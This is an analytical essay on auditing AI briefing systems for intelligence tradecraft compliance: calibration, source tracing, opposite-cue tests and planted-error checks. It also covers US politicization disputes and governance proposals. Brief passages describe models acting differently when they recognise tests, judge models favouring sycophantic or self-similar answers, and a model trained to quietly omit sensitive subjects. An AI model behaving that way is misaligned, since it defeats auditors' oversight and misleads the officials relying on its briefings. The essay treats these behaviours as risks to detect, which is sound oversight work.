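In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, the intelligence staff of the US Air Force's 55th Wing put an open question to researchers. They ask how to verify that a language model is objective, independent of political considerations and traceable to its sources. They point out that the same input can produce different outputs, so one good answer is weak evidence of compliance.

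An early proposal was to grade the system instead of its answers. *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (Blasch, Sung and Nguyen, 2021) turned the nine tradecraft standards into a checklist, with a score of 0 to 3 for each. A system that summarised reports would score well on separating evidence from judgment if it gave the number of reports behind each summary, linked to them and documented its assumptions. It would score badly on alternatives if it offered only one summary when the data were noisy. The paper's examples were hypothetical, so they couldn't show that a high score made a system more useful.

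In *Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, Salehi, Ba and colleagues (2023) tested that with professionals. They built two versions of a system that compares passport-style photographs with live images. The high-scoring version showed its confidence and details of its training data, while the low-scoring one gave little more than its verdict. They also built two versions of a tool for summarising documents, and had intelligence analysts use one or the other to investigate a fictional terrorist plot.

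| | High-scoring version | Low-scoring version |
|---|---|---|
| Scorecard total from 146 airport officers (9–36) | 26.5 | 21.0 |
| Officers' trust, on one of two questionnaires | 4.62 | 4.18 |
| Officers' accuracy in matching faces | 77% | 75% |
| Scorecard total from 23 analysts (9–36) | 27.8 | 19.9 |
| Quality score of analysts' reports | 2.82 | 3.33 |

Neither difference in performance was statistically significant, and 23 analysts are too few to rule out a useful effect. But the face-matching result is a reason to be cautious about scorecards. Officers trusted the version with the higher score more, although both versions used the same algorithm, which was right only about 60% of the time on difficult pairs. Salehi and colleagues didn't measure whether that trust matched the system's performance. A minister might likewise trust an AI briefer because it displays sources and confidence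 levels, even if its forecasts are poor.

### Automatic reviewers

The US government has also paid for research into software that reviews analysts' drafts. *REASON*, from the intelligence agencies' research funder IARPA, describes a programme to build a tool that works like a grammar checker but comments on evidence and reasoning. In an interview for DefenseScoop's *IARPA to develop novel AI that automatically generates tips*, the programme's manager, Steven Rieber, gave the example of an analyst who presses a button, learns of a report that contradicts the draft, and lowers the stated confidence. He also said that software producing whole reports would have to be "just about perfect", but the CIA evidently went ahead with such software before it met that standard.

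IARPA planned two phases, of 24 and 18 months, with an independent team testing the systems. Its programme page sets out aims but no results. The testing plans are still useful for designing audits because they address problems that a simple checklist does not cover. In *REASONBAA Amendment2 QandA*, its answers to bidders, IARPA said that a good system must distinguish a persuasive report from a well-reasoned one. Each system could suggest up to eight pieces of additional evidence, and would get less credit for repeating the same point.

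The testers would first list the best evidence for each problem, then add to the list if a system found something better. They would not penalise a system for finding a valid flaw they had missed. An auditor could use the same approach to check whether an AI briefer considers good alternatives. Specialists would list plausible explanations for the cabinet leak, then extend the list whenever the briefer or another model proposed one they accepted.

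At the end of each phase, people would write reports using the tool, and raters would grade the reports on six of the nine standards: sourcing, uncertainty, assumptions, alternatives, logic and accuracy. The raters wouldn't grade visuals, which caused a lot of disagreement in the 2019 study. They also wouldn't grade relevance, so a well-reasoned report on the wrong question could still score well.

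Many operators will use a general-purpose model as a judge, which is cheaper than hiring three trained raters and can read every product instead of a sample. An older method, counting the words a report shares with a model answer, is a poor substitute. *LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents* (2024) found that such measures gave unusually high scores even to reports from different datasets, because intelligence reports share so much vocabulary. Word counting would also rate "The port will likely close" and "The port will likely stay open" as nearly identical, although they make opposite predictions.

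A judge model has biases of its own, such as the tendency to favor sycophantic answers described earlier. It may also overrate writing that resembles its own, especially if the same model wrote the briefing. An operator can test for this by giving the judge pairs of human and AI products, with names removed, that experts have already compared. The judge should choose the AI product no more often than the experts did. Running the same judge 15 times won't remove a bias like this, because the formula for averaging raters assumes that their errors are independent, and copies of one model make many of the same errors.

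Planted mistakes provide a more direct test. *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026) inserted defects into cybersecurity analysts' reports and checked by hand whether judge models' comments identified them. One kind of defect involved removing or blurring words such as "because" and "based on", so that a report still reached a firm conclusion but no longer justified it. In another case, the report dismissed a possible attack simply because routine operations use the same kind of traffic.

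An operator could plant errors in the port briefing by changing "discussed a closure" to "drawn up plans for a closure", or by deleting the assumption about parliament. If the judge caught 28 of 40 planted errors, it would probably miss many real ones too. The same test works on human reviewers.

### A workable audit

An audit is more informative if it reports several separate measurements instead of one compliance score. Excellent citations shouldn't make up for a briefer's biased forecasts. Some of the measurements don't depend on anyone's opinion of the writing.

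For every answer, the operator should log the question, the standing instructions, the model version and settings, the documents retrieved and the answer's full text. Software, not the model, should record which documents the model opened. Each forecast also needs a deadline and a rule for deciding whether the event happened. For the port, the rule could be "closed to foreign ships for at least 24 hours." The Cipher Brief argues that nobody should revise a recorded judgment, so that analysts answer for their original forecasts.

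**Score the forecasts that have resolved.** Suppose the auditor collects all the events that the briefer rated at 80% and wants to know whether they really happen only 70% of the time. If the briefer is well calibrated, the share that happens will vary around 80% with a standard error of:

√(0.8 × 0.2 / *n*) = 0.4 / √*n*

For the ten-point gap to equal two standard errors, 0.8/√*n* must be 0.1, so the auditor needs *n* = 64 forecasts. If the briefer is calibrated, about 51 of the events should happen, and fewer than 45 would be a warning sign.

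But 64 is a bare minimum. If the true rate is 70%, the expected number is also about 45, so the auditor would notice the fault only about half the time. Noticing it four times out of five would take about 140 forecasts. The forecasts also need to be fairly independent. If the 64 came from 16 disputes, with four related forecasts about each, they might contain only as much information as 26 separate ones. (That assumes a correlation of 0.5 between outcomes in the same dispute.)

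Severe overconfidence, like that of Draft A's 95% forecast, would show up in a sample of about 20.

The auditor can also pool forecasts from different bands. To stop errors in opposite directions cancelling out, the auditor first turns each forecast below 50% into a forecast that the event won't happen. The expected number of correct forecasts is the sum of the probabilities *f*, with a standard error of √Σ*f*(1 − *f*). With 100 forecasts at 60%, 60 at 80% and 40 at 95%, a calibrated briefer would expect 146 correct, with a standard error of about 6. A total below 134 would suggest overconfidence, although it wouldn't show which bands the errors came from.

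**An auditor can trace claims to their sources.** They pick factual claims at random, open the passage cited for each and decide whether it supports the claim. The sample should include claims without citations, plus extra claims that a main judgment depends on. Earlier citation audits found so many unsupported claims that a small sample will often reveal a problem. Proving that a briefer is reliable takes a larger sample, because even if all 60 claims in a sample check out, the true error rate could still be as high as 5%.

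**An auditor can ask the same question with opposite policy cues.** In one version the minister has promised parliament that she will reroute the grain, and in the other she has promised that she won't. Neither promise is evidence about the port, so the forecasts should match. Allen and Peterson's hospital experiment shows why the auditor should repeat each version many times. If the estimate normally varies by about 8 points from run to run, then with 30 runs of each version, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 2 points, which is precise enough to detect a shift of 5 points.

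As in training, the auditor should add a version in which the minister reports real news, which should change the forecast.

**Experts should grade a sample of the products.** At least three people should grade each one, after practising together on examples and without knowing whether a person or a model wrote it. The sample should include randomly chosen products, to represent ordinary work, and high-stakes ones. Planted errors can also help estimate how many genuine errors the reviewers missed. If reviewers catch 30 of 40 planted errors and also find 15 genuine ones, the sample probably contains about 20 genuine errors, assuming both kinds are equally hard to spot. Experts can also look for problems the other checks miss, such as an overlooked explanation or a fair-sounding paragraph that leans towards rerouting.

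### Too few outcomes, and altered ones

The forecast check is the slowest part of the audit. If a tenth of a briefer's forecasts are at 80%, the auditor needs 640 resolved forecasts to get 64 in that band. About a third of the forecasts in the Canadian study couldn't be scored cleanly, and at that rate the briefer would have to make about 960 forecasts. A small trade ministry might not ask that many questions in a decade. An operator can speed up the check by giving the briefer hundreds of test questions, but good results on questions about elections and exchange rates may not carry over to questions about secret cabinet decisions.

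Officials can also change the outcomes by acting on the forecasts. Suppose a perfectly calibrated briefer issues 64 warnings at 80%. Officials act on half of them and prevent half of the events those warnings predicted. About 26 events follow the warnings they ignored and 13 follow those they acted on. That is 39 out of 64, or about 60%, so the briefer looks badly overconfident because officials used its warnings to prevent some of the events.

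Officials probably act on the warnings they find most convincing, so excluding those warnings from the audit would leave an unrepresentative sample. A better solution is for the briefer to forecast what will happen if the minister does nothing, and for the auditor to score only the cases in which she did nothing. This still leaves out some of the most important decisions, for which the auditor has to rely on checking the evidence and reasoning.

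Outsiders can see whether a port closes, but they may never learn whether a cabinet took a vote. Evaluators with security clearances can score forecasts about secret outcomes and publish only totals, such as how many events rated 80% likely happened. IARPA planned a similar arrangement for its REASON program, in which the government would test the systems on classified data and give developers an unclassified summary, even if their staff had clearances.

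### Updates and test recognition

The operator may replace a model before its 90-day forecasts come due. If a new version is installed halfway through the audit, the 64 forecasts split into two groups of 32, each with a standard error of about 7 points. The auditor can then no longer reliably detect a ten-point fault in either version. Combining the groups would give an average that might not be accurate for either one.

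The operator could keep one version in service until enough of its forecasts resolve, but that might keep officials from using a much better model. Running the old and new versions side by side for a few months is a reasonable compromise. The auditor can repeat the source check and the opposite-cue test within days of an update, and treat the new version's calibration as unproven until enough of its own forecasts resolve.

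A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. It could, for example, work more carefully on an invented minister's tidy dilemma than on a real minister's hurried request. Auditors can make tests harder to recognise by adapting old requests from the log, keeping the typing errors and irrelevant attachments, and sending them through the system that officials use. They should also compare the test results with a sample of ordinary answers. If 95% of citations are sound in tests but only 80% are in daily work, the test results are misleading, whether because the model recognised the tests or because they were too easy.

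### What an outsider could check

An auditor without a security clearance could carry out a large part of this work.

| Check | Possible with public material | Requires secret access |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | Scoring questions about public events | Scoring forecasts about hidden events |
| Sources | Comparing claims with public documents | Comparing claims with agents' reports and intercepts |
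| Independence | Running opposite-cue tests with invented officials | Seeing how real officials word their requests |
| Reasoning | Planting errors in sample briefings | Grading the briefings that ministers received |
| Logs | Confirming that nobody has altered an entry | Reading the entries |

The outsider would need access to the system officials use, with the same model version and standing instructions. A test of the developer's public chatbot could miss an instruction to avoid embarrassing the government. If the instructions are secret, a cleared official could run the outsider's questions and return the answers.

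Outsiders can check the logs without reading them if the operator publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each forecast on the day the briefer makes it. The fingerprint is a short code, calculated from the text, that changes if anyone alters a word. When the operator later releases the forecast, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the text is the original. The operator should also number the forecasts, since otherwise it could release only the successful ones.

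## Who should set and enforce the standards?

An audit can show that someone has distorted an AI briefer's forecast, but it changes nothing unless a person with authority receives the finding and acts on it. American intelligence agencies have offices and procedures for handling such findings about human analysts' work. These offices and procedures came under severe strain in 2025 and 2026, when officials cited the standards as a reason to withdraw analysis.

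### The offices around the rules

ODNI makes the head of each agency responsible for training analysts in ICD 203 every year, grading finished products, and naming a person or office to answer analysts' concerns. The training draws on evaluators' findings, and ODNI selects exemplary products to teach with. Analysts who disagree with a judgment can record their dissent, as Energy Department analysts did in 2002.

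An analyst under pressure to change a judgment can go to the analytic ombuds, who can give confidential advice, arbitrate, recommend changes or open an inquiry. Analysts outside ODNI must first use their own agency's procedures, unless they believe those procedures won't keep the complaint confidential. The ombuds works independently and holds no other job at ODNI, but reports to its deputy director for mission integration. A complaint about pressure from the top of ODNI therefore goes to someone who reports to its leadership.

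| Institution | What it does for human analysts | Closest counterpart for an AI briefer |
|---|---|---|
| Annual training | Refreshes the rules and teaches from graded products | The developer retrains the model, and the operator repeats its tests after each update. |
| Product review | Finds faults that nobody has complained about | Reviewers grade the briefer's answers in the same way. |
| Dissent | Shows the customer a competing judgment | A specialist or a different model answers separately, and the customer sees both answers. |
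| Ombuds | Lets an author report pressure in confidence | None |

A complaint to the ombuds starts when an analyst notices that someone has changed a judgment and cares enough to report it. Suppose the trade ministry's software contains a standing instruction to keep port forecasts above 70%. The model may comply without objecting, and the minister can't complain about an instruction she doesn't know about. The operator could have the model flag instructions that conflict with the standards, but whoever wrote the instruction could probably turn off the flag too.

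Complaints about an AI briefer will therefore have to come mostly from people around it, such as the civil servants who maintain its instructions and the developer's engineers. These people would need the same confidentiality that analysts have. The ombuds would also need access to the logs to open an inquiry when nobody has complained.

### The Tren de Aragua assessment

Days after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, the White House asked the National Intelligence Council whether Venezuela's government had directed Tren de Aragua, a criminal gang, to invade the United States. The council writes the intelligence agencies' most senior joint assessments. Curlee, then on the National Security Council staff, passed on the request. She writes that its wording nearly matched the conditions for using the Alien Enemies Act of 1798, which had last been invoked in the Second World War.

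The council concluded that Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, had not directed the gang to enter the country, which undercut the administration's case in court. Curlee writes that the chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, pressed the council's acting chair to "rethink" the finding, but he refused.

Just Security reports that after the press obtained details of the assessment in late March, Gabbard called the leak a "politicization of intelligence". Her office released a revised version in early May under freedom of information law, and within days she fired the acting chair and his deputy. Her deputy chief of staff called the two officials "Biden holdovers" and said they were fired for "politicizing intelligence".

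A director can reasonably want senior officials she trusts, and leaks damage that trust. But the public explanation identified no error in the assessment's sources or reasoning, and the request to rethink it came before the dismissals. On that evidence, the acting chair probably lost his job because of the assessment's conclusion. Curlee has a personal stake in the wider dispute because she also lost her job early in Trump's second term, according to Nawaz and Vela of the broadcaster PBS.

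### Nineteen withdrawn products

On 20 February 2026, CIA director John Ratcliffe ordered the retraction or substantial revision of 19 finished intelligence reports. The CIA (2026) said the reports fell short of tradecraft standards and "failed to be independent of political consideration". The President's Intelligence Advisory Board had identified them after reviewing hundreds of reports from the past decade, and an internal review led by deputy director Michael Ellis had agreed.

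The agency published redacted versions of three. One, from 2015, covered pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa. Another, from July 2020, warned that shortages of contraceptives during the pandemic threatened economic development. The most recent, from October 2021, covered women's role in recruiting and radicalising white violent extremists.

An agency should withdraw bad work. There is also some basis for suspecting that earlier analysts had deferred to their political leaders. The Intercept (2024) describes a study by the research organisation RAND with several examples of bias under President Obama. In one, the former defence intelligence analyst John Gentry said that superiors had told analysts to avoid terms that might prompt criticism of the administration's policy. He also complained of "politicization by omission", in which analysts left out subjects that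 might displease their superiors.

Curlee acknowledges that Ratcliffe's earlier review of the assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election also found real problems. The assessment was prepared on a compressed timetable and included the Steele dossier, a file of unverified claims about Trump, over senior analysts' objections. She adds that the bipartisan Senate Intelligence Committee nevertheless judged the assessment sound.

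Critics of the 2026 retractions reply that the agency wrongly treated a report's subject as evidence of bias. In The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem*, a former analyst argues that analysts follow the questions policymakers ask, so a sensitive subject doesn't show that they favoured a policy. Stabile (2026) writes in *Pulling Reports, Playing Politics* that former officials who read the three redacted reports found no bias or poor tradecraft. They thought the reports reflected what earlier administrations had wanted to know. Those administrations included Trump's own, since he was president when the contraceptives report came out.

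Stabile defends the 2021 report in more detail. The report discussed supporters of two groups that Trump's first administration had named in its 2018 counterterrorism strategy. Later events also supported its main judgment, that women were taking on newer roles in propaganda and recruitment. In 2025 a court sentenced Dallas Humber, who had produced propaganda and recruited for a terrorist network, to 30 years in prison. Stabile also notes that Trump's appointees to the advisory board include Devin Nunes, a former congressman known for disputing the agencies' findings on Russia.

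Humber's conviction supports the report's judgment, but it doesn't show that the analysts described their sources properly or considered alternatives. A defence of one report also can't settle whether the other 18 were sound. The CIA's announcement is even weaker evidence, because it doesn't identify which tradecraft standard any of the products broke, or where. Outsiders can't check the 16 products that remain secret.

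A review of this kind can also condemn reports partly by chance. Suppose one reviewer grades 300 reports and withdraws the 19 with the lowest marks. If the marks follow a bell curve, those 19 will average about 2 standard deviations below the mean. But a single rater's reliability was only 0.37 in the experiment with 64 reports described earlier. At that reliability, a second reviewer who hadn't seen the marks would place the same 19 reports only about 0.7 standard deviations below the mean on average. Ellis's review provided a second opinion, but it apparently started from the board's list.

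### Whose mistakes count?

Five months later, the White House published a CIA note that did not meet several of the same standards. On 16 July 2026, Trump gave a televised address alleging that China had interfered in the 2020 election, and his administration released intelligence files to support him. Curlee describes one of them, a three-page note stating that the Chinese Communist Party had resolved in 2018 to defeat Trump. The note had no date, serial number, authoring office or description of its sources, and it did not use the required language of probability. A more equivocal note on Venezuela, written by the CIA's analysts and included in the same release, had all of these elements.

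The China note may have been a summary of raw reports, in which case ICD 203 might not strictly apply to it. Readers would then have even less reason to prefer it to the agencies' joint conclusion that China did not intend to try to affect the election.

The port forecast shows how an official could misuse a valid standard. The briefer's 60% estimate depends on one unconfirmed newspaper report, so a ministry that disliked the estimate could withdraw it and truthfully cite weak sourcing. Draft A, which puts the chance of closure at 95%, depends on the same report. If the ministry leaves Draft A in circulation, it has used a real fault to remove the better forecast. A reviewer therefore has to check both whether the complaint is true and whether the ministry applies the same rule to forecasts it likes.

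This kind of selective enforcement is a danger under any government. In *The Intelligence Community's Politicization*, Betts observes that partisans on both sides have accused the agencies of grave politicization, and warns that this threatens the integrity that makes their assessments trustworthy. If each new administration can withdraw its predecessors' work for bias without giving specific reasons, readers will eventually assume that retractions reflect who won the election.

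### What analysts report

The CIA's ombuds surveys analysts every year. In July 2026, Shane Harris reported in The Atlantic that the number of analysts who feared political influence was undermining objectivity had risen significantly since Trump's return (*CIA Officers Can Sense the Threat Within*, opening reproduced in Outside the Beltway's *Politicizing Intelligence*). Some survey comments described pressure to reach preferred outcomes. Respondents were particularly discouraged that Gabbard had stripped more than three dozen serving and former officials of their clearances, according to Raw Story's *CIA staffers secretly admit they're scared by Trump's impact on agency* (2026).

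The CIA hasn't published the results, so Harris relied on several people familiar with them. The survey is voluntary, and he couldn't establish how many people answered. Worried analysts may have been more likely to respond, or less likely because they were afraid to. The rise is more informative than any single year's level, because these problems probably affected earlier surveys too, though not necessarily to the same degree.

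A separate survey that the law requires across the intelligence agencies appears to point the same way. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, has reviewed it and told Reuters that in 2025 the workforce had begun to "feel very real political pressure" (published in The Jerusalem Post as *US spy agencies to be investigated over Donald Trump handling, Democrats say*). He also said that analysts were hesitating to write about controversial topics. Himes is a political opponent of the administration and this survey is also unpublished, but he describes the same omission that Gentry complained of under Obama.

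ODNI is also much weaker. Gabbard cut its staff by about 40%. *Gradually, and Then Suddenly* (Curlee and Feinberg, 2026) reports that after she left, the acting director, Bill Pulte, fired the head of the Office of Mission Integration in one of his first acts. The analytic ombuds appears to report to that post. Pulte also dismissed at least 21 career staff of the National Intelligence Council. The Senate confirmed a permanent director, Jay Clayton, on 28 July (Roll Call, *Jay Clayton confirmed as director of national intelligence*, 2026).

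### Government rules for AI

Intelligence agencies have their own rules for AI in ICD 505, ODNI's January 2025 directive *Artificial Intelligence*. It requires agencies to design AI systems so that staff can meet ICD 203 where it is relevant. Staff must be able to challenge and reject a system's recommendations, and they remain responsible for any analysis they draw from it. Agencies should tell customers, perhaps with a watermark, when AI produced or substantially influenced what they receive, unless security or operational reasons prevent it.

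Under the rule on responsibility, an officer was accountable for the judgments in the CIA's first AI-generated report even if, as Semafor's account suggests, nobody reviewed it. But the rule doesn't ensure that anyone reads a report before it reaches the customer.

ODNI also requires agencies to list their models in a central registry, audit them periodically and tell users how to report bias. An agency must give at least 30 days' notice of a planned change that could seriously affect another agency's work. These duties are useful for an AI briefer, whose forecasts can change with a model update.

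The directive relies on ICD 203 to address analytic bias, but ICD 203 has no test designed for AI models. Agencies audit their own systems and can waive the minimum safeguards against risk, but must report each waiver within three days. Most of the directive doesn't cover free public chatbots that analysts use on the same terms as everyone else. Parts of it also soon became outdated. ODNI gave some duties to the intelligence agencies' diversity chief in the same month that Trump ordered the government to close its diversity offices.

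Civil departments come under a different rule. The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order that Trump signed on 23 July, allows agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The truth-seeking principle is close to the tradecraft standards, since it says models should answer requests for facts or analysis truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

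The neutrality principle bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers. The order allows exceptions for national security systems, according to ETO AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government*, a summary in a database of AI laws. The principle therefore matters most to departments outside the intelligence agencies, where ICD 203 doesn't apply and an official like the trade minister would work.

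A government has good reason to insist on something like this. A company whose model briefs an elected minister has no mandate from voters, so it shouldn't use the briefings to promote its own politics. But the order gives "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as an example of bias and includes no example from the other side of American politics. Stabile notes that a senior CIA official used nearly the same words to dismiss the three published reports. If a health department's AI briefer wrote about contraceptive shortages today, an official who disliked the subject might object on the same grounds.

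The order takes effect through contracts. The Office of Management and Budget issued its guidance for agencies, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, on 11 December 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert, agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The law firm Crowell & Moring advises vendors to study the new contract clauses carefully to reduce the risk of termination (*In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, 2025). Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for requiring only weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

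Vague rules and severe penalties could make a vendor as cautious as an analyst who fears punishment. The vendor might train its next model to avoid a subject altogether to protect a federal contract. Analysts who avoided a subject would at least know what they were leaving out, and could tell an ombuds or a congressional committee. A model trained to avoid it might omit the same information for every department that used it, and its users might never notice.

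An operator could test for this by asking the briefer matched questions about subjects that each party finds awkward, then comparing how fully it answers. Testing by the vendor is a poor substitute, because the vendor could lose the contract if it reports a problem.

### Developers' rules

Developers also publish rules for their models. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to be calibrated about its confidence, to use neutral terms on contested political questions and generally not to volunteer its opinions on them. OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. Documents like these cover far more people than ICD 203 does, including the many officials who consult a commercial chatbot on their own. They are also public, so anyone can compare a model's behaviour with what its developer promised.

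But general rules leave out much of what a briefer needs. A model can express uncertainty honestly and still not use a fixed probability scale, separate likelihood from confidence, or cite the original source. Reluctance to give opinions is appropriate when a minister asks which party has the better trade policy, but not when she asks whether a port will close. A developer also can't write detailed rules that suit every government, since the British and American scales use different terms for a 40% chance.

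The larger problem is that the same developer writes the rules, trains the model, tests it and sells it. It can revise the rules at any time, and a foreign government has little say. When Sweden's prime minister asks an American chatbot for a second opinion, no Swedish institution has set the standard for the answer. A developer's rules work best as a minimum for every customer, with each government adding its own requirements for official briefings. The developer should disclose rule changes that could affect those briefings, just as ODNI expects agencies to warn each other about changes to shared systems.

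### Putting the standards into law

Curlee wants Congress to write the American standards into law so that the director no longer has sole control of them. She argues that ICD 203 binds analysts but not the leaders who suppress their work, and that a director can rewrite it or use it as a pretext. Under her proposal, directors could still overrule their analysts, but anyone who recalled or substantially revised a product would have to give written reasons, send them to the intelligence committees and preserve any dissents.

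She would also give the ombuds the protections of an inspector general, a government watchdog with a degree of legal independence. The ombuds would report directly to the congressional committees, and nobody could remove the ombuds without advance written notice. If a director removed the chair of the National Intelligence Council, Congress would receive written notice and the ombuds's independent review. Intelligence documents released to the public would have to state which office wrote them and when.

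These rules would have exposed the weak points in both American disputes by requiring the CIA to explain what was wrong with each of the 19 products and by requiring a date and an author on the China note.

They would need some changes to work for an AI briefer, because a ministry can suppress the briefer's judgment without recalling anything. It can add a standing instruction, cut off a source or install another model, and the 60% forecast may never appear again. The law would have to treat such changes as revisions and require the ministry to record what it changed and why, keep the old version available to auditors, and run both versions on the same past questions. To avoid notifying a committee of every routine update, the law could require notice only when a change moved forecasts by more than a set amount, perhaps five percentage points on average.

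A statute should fix these duties and leave the detailed wording to officials. If Congress wrote the probability table into law, correcting a badly chosen band would take another act of Congress. ODNI has amended ICD 203 twice since 2015 without one. That flexibility is useful for technical details, but it is dangerous when the same director can change the rule, apply it and supervise the person who hears complaints about it.

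A law can't guarantee that leaders will obey it. Congress wrote the principles of objectivity and political independence into the 2004 reform act, but those principles didn't protect the council's acting chair. Curlee concedes that people may reasonably doubt whether any reform could restrain an administration willing to bend the law. Independent bodies are vulnerable too. Curlee and Feinberg cite the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, whose only real power was to expose abuses. In their view, it lost even that power when the administration fired its Democratic members in 2025.

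Reporting to Congress also makes enforcement depend on who controls Congress. The Jerusalem Post reports that the agencies faced little scrutiny under the Republican majority of the past two years, while Democrats are preparing investigations for January 2027, when they take over the House committees. Each party has more reason to investigate the other's president than its own. An ombuds should therefore send findings to the senior members of both parties at the same time, so a majority can't keep them to itself.

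A legal duty to collect information may survive political pressure better than a duty to be objective. Himes could see the 2025 survey because the law required the agencies to conduct one, whatever their leaders thought of the results. An equivalent duty for an AI briefer would be to log every forecast, score it when the outcome is known and give the results to someone outside the ministry.

Most countries have no analytic ombuds, and a small trade ministry is unlikely to create one. Its parliament could give the job to the state audit office, which already examines the work of ministries and usually doesn't answer to ministers. The ministry would set the standards. The auditors would pick which briefings to examine, partly at random, and have them graded by people who didn't know which forecasts the minister had liked. The office would also keep a copy of every forecast, so if the ministry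 withdrew the 60% estimate for relying on a single source, the auditors could ask why it had kept the 95% one.
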